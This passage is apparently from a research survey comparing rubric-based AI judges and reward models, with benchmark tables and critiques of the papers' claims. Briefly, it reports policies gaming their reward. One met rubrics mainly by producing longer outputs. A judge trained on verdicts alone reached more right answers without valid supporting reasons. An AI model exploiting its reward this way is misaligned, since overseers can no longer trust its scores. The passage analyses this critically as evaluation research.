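| AI judge's overall score | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| Rubrics written by a model | 39.5% | 28.2% | 51.5% |
| Rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| People's rubrics and a fixed general list | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| People's rubrics and criteria from single outputs | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
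| People's rubrics and criteria from pairs (starting model) | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| People's rubrics and criteria from pairs (previous version) | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The paper reports gains of up to 8 points over human-written rubrics alone, which matches the rise from 46.4% to 55.0% on AlpacaEval. After correction for length, the same policy gained only 2.4 points, compared with 2.3 for a fixed general list of criteria.

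Training on human-written rubrics gave more worrying results. It raised the uncorrected win rate by 16 points but left the length-corrected rate unchanged. The policy also met more of the criteria on new prompts, with its average rubric score rising from 55.4 to 61.0, so it seems to have satisfied the rubrics largely by writing more. However, the length-corrected rate also comes from an AI judge, so people might have seen some improvement.

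Rezaei and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, and the rubric leaves some out. Then

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ K · Σ |w_missing|

where g_true and g_rubric are the training updates under the full list and under the rubric, and K depends on the policy. The less weight is missing, the closer the update must be to the right one. But the result assumes that the judge checks every criterion correctly, that the existing weights are right, and that one true list exists. For the necklace question, people who prefer brevity and people who prefer detail would have different lists.

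The model that writes the new criteria is given two outputs but no human preference between them, so it has to choose which differences to reward. An AI judge's unstated preferences can therefore also influence training through the criteria it writes.

### Rubrics learned from preference pairs

In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) derive criteria from human choices. A language model reads two outputs and a label showing which one a person preferred, then writes a rubric to explain that preference. A judge applies the rubric to the same two outputs. If the judge doesn't pick the one the person preferred, the model revises the rubric, up to ten times.

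To remove repetition, the researchers turn each criterion into an embedding and look for a small, varied set. They measure variety by

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

where E contains the embeddings, n is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is set to 0.5. If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion scores 0.80. An exact duplicate leaves the total at 0.80, while an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The process stopped after 70 preference pairs, with about 60 criteria grouped under five headings.

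Here are the results on RewardBench 2:

| Judge or reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard's judging prompt | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, principles from an earlier method | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, learned rubric | 80.9% |
| Skywork-V2 reward model, based on Qwen3-8B | 78.2% |
| Skywork-V2 reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that their judge scored 80.91%, beating the 78.20% of a reward model trained on 26 million pairs. They call this a 370,000-fold reduction in data, but that figure includes only the 70 pairs used to write the rubric and excludes the data Qwen3-8B had already been trained on. The judge scored 74.4% with no pairs, and a handwritten prompt raised this to 78.9%. The learned rubric added another two points.

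With a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, the rubric raised accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.9%. The method is also slower than a reward model, partly because it relies on repeated votes from the judge.

Some evidence suggests that these rubrics reduce length bias in training. The researchers used a judge with the rubric to label pairs, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO. The trained model won 54.2% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, or 57.0% after correction for style. Training on labels from a Skywork reward model gave 55.1%, or 50.3% after the correction. The Skywork figures come from another research group's paper, so other differences in training could explain part of the gap.

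The method can't distinguish good labels from bad ones, because the model looks for criteria that support whichever answer annotators preferred, even if they were mistaken. It would look for a criterion such as concision if they chose the short necklace answer, or detail if they chose the long one, and either rubric could pass the check. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, whose developers had removed strong disagreements, so the experiment shows little about contested pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 is more convincing for questions with checkable answers than for questions of taste.

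Checking revised rubrics against the labels seems to have mattered less than one might expect. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the score on RewardBench 2 was 82.3% with the check and 82.0% without it. On RM-Bench, it was 88.1% with the check and 85.8% without it.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, also build checklists from preference pairs, but apply them to the policy's reasoning, as a supplement to a reward model's overall score for the final answer. When GPT-4.1 compared Qwen2.5-7B policies trained with and without the checklist in the reward, the policy trained with it had a win rate 10.9 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

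### Criteria from the differences between two outputs

Many criteria in a rubric don't help to compare a given pair of outputs, because both outputs meet them. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the judge list the differences between two outputs before it writes any criteria. The judge follows general guidelines for choosing and weighting the criteria. It then compares the outputs on each criterion, using a scale from −2 to +2, and a program calculates the weighted average.

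With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the system's accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 90.7%, compared with 84.1% for the best reward model tested. Accuracy fell to 88.9% without the step that lists differences, to 86.2% when the judge wrote criteria from the request alone, and to 86.1% when it scored each output separately. These results support starting from differences. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B as the judge, accuracy was 75.1%, below the 78.2% of a reward model based on the same language model.

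The researchers also used human labels to shape this system, automatically revising its guidelines to increase agreement with the labels on about 2,000 pairs. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%. None of those pairs came from the benchmarks, so memorising the test does not explain the gain. But this process would favour any guideline that predicts the labels, including one that matches a bias the annotators share.

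Replacing a reward model with the system during training raised a policy's average score on five benchmarks from 68.4 to 71.3. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. Scores on the other four benchmarks changed by between −1.0 and +4.2 points.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to list the differences between two outputs, mark each as material or immaterial, write criteria based on the material ones, and apply them to reach a verdict. To produce training examples, the researchers had another model write the criteria without seeing the outputs, so that it could not write them to justify the output it preferred.

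Under the instructions, length and decorative formatting do not count unless the prompt asks for them. This protects the judge from a known bias, but it also excludes a real source of disagreement. An annotator who prefers the short necklace answer because it is short would have no valid reason under this rule. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined.

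One experiment shows why agreement with labels is a poor test of a judge's reasons. After initial training, the judge was right on 84.2% of RewardBench pairs. When the researchers then rewarded it for correct verdicts alone, accuracy rose to 85.4%, but the rate of correct verdicts without matching evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. The full method also rewarded only correct verdicts, but the reward increased with the share of reference reasons the judge found. Accuracy then reached 86.1%, and the rate of correct verdicts without matching evidence fell to 5.1%.

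The reference reasons depend on the labels, because a language model wrote them and Chen and colleagues kept only examples in which its verdict matched the recorded preference. On HelpSteer3, they tested the judge only on pairs where the annotators agreed, and it recovered 79.6% of the reference reasons. The judge therefore learned to justify accepted labels more thoroughly, which may not help when the label is in dispute.

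The claim that RightDiff surpasses all open-source reward models is also too strong. RightDiff averages 81.1% across RewardBench and RM-Bench, but the comparison leaves out the Skywork-V2 model based on the same Qwen3-8B, which averages about 88% according to figures listed by Xie and colleagues.

### Small models as rubric judges

Rubrics might be expected to help small judges most, since each check is simpler than an overall choice. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested this with three small Qwen3 models and rubrics written for each part of RewardBench. The judges gave verdicts without reasoning first. Accuracy changed as follows when the researchers added a rubric:

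| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 64.0% → 71.0% | 44.5% → 44.7% | 47.8% → 44.0% | 51.5% → 51.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5% → 87.3% | 46.6% → 49.7% | 71.6% → 84.5% | 65.8% → 63.4% |
| 4 billion | 95.1% → 93.2% | 60.1% → 68.9% | 84.2% → 95.3% | 77.1% → 78.5% |

Three of the twelve results got worse, and four improved by less than two points. Letting the largest judge reason before its verdict, without a rubric, helped more than the rubric did on everything except safety. The safety rubrics described what a good refusal contains and when a refusal goes too far. These are matters of policy that a judge can't work out by reasoning, which may be why the rubric helped there. The smallest judge, however, got worse on safety with the rubric.

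Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a small model's activations may indicate whether an output meets a criterion even when its written verdict does not. On science questions, written verdicts from a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.443 on macro-F1, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. A probe of the same model's activations scored 0.835.

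When the probe supplied the reward in training, a policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the score rose to 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. These results suggest that rubric training could need much less computation. However, the probe learned from GPT-4o's labels, so it imitates GPT-4o's judgement, and a higher rubric score does not show that people would prefer the policy's outputs.

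### Whether rubrics make judges agree

Most of these trials measure how well a judge with a rubric matches a recorded label. That is different from measuring whether two judges agree more often when they use the same rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues come close to answering the second question, and report that rubrics reduce the variation between judges of different sizes. The final scores of policies trained with four different judges ranged from 25.0% to 27.9% with rubrics (2.9 points) and from 22.0% to 25.4% without (3.4 points). That 0.5-point difference is small given only four training runs of each kind. The scores are also for finished policies, so they can't show whether the judges agreed about any particular output.

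In another test, Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made judges of every size better at picking the preferred answer from about 3,000 pairs. A language model had produced each rejected answer by deliberately damaging a good one, for example by removing a safety warning. The test therefore shows that rubrics help judges notice such damage, but not whether they help when both answers are good.

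Feng and colleagues' experiment is more direct, although it concerns consistency within one judge. When the judge used a single list of criteria for each question, most of the conflicts that came from swapping the order of the answers remained.

Other studies compared AI and human judgements of individual criteria. Rezaei and colleagues had people check outputs against rubrics for 1,000 prompts, then compared several AI graders' scores with those judgements. The graders' average AUROC was 0.811 on everyday prompts and 0.768 on expert ones, so they scored an unmet criterion above a met one about a fifth of the time. In Xie, Zhao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and a human audit agreed on 90.9% of checks, weighted by importance. They disagreed mostly about softer criteria such as clarity and completeness.

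Judges can agree on most single checks and still disagree on the winner. Under the necklace rubric that gives detail more weight than concision, the long answer should win. But if each judge gets 10% of the checks wrong at random, a judge will pick the long answer only 71% of the time, and two judges will reach the same result only 58% of the time. The gap between the answers is small, so one mistaken check on accuracy or usefulness can reverse it.

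Leaving out the two criteria that both answers meet would raise these figures to 81% and 68%. This may partly explain why criteria based on differences worked better for Jia and colleagues. Copies of the same AI judge would agree more often than this, because their errors would overlap.

A direct test would give the same contested pairs to two groups of annotators, one with a rubric and one without, and compare the agreement within each group, measured by kappa. If the researchers fixed the weights of the rubric's criteria, agreement could rise simply because everyone had to use the same weights, even if half the annotators disliked the result, so the researchers would also need to ask each annotator whether they accept the winner.
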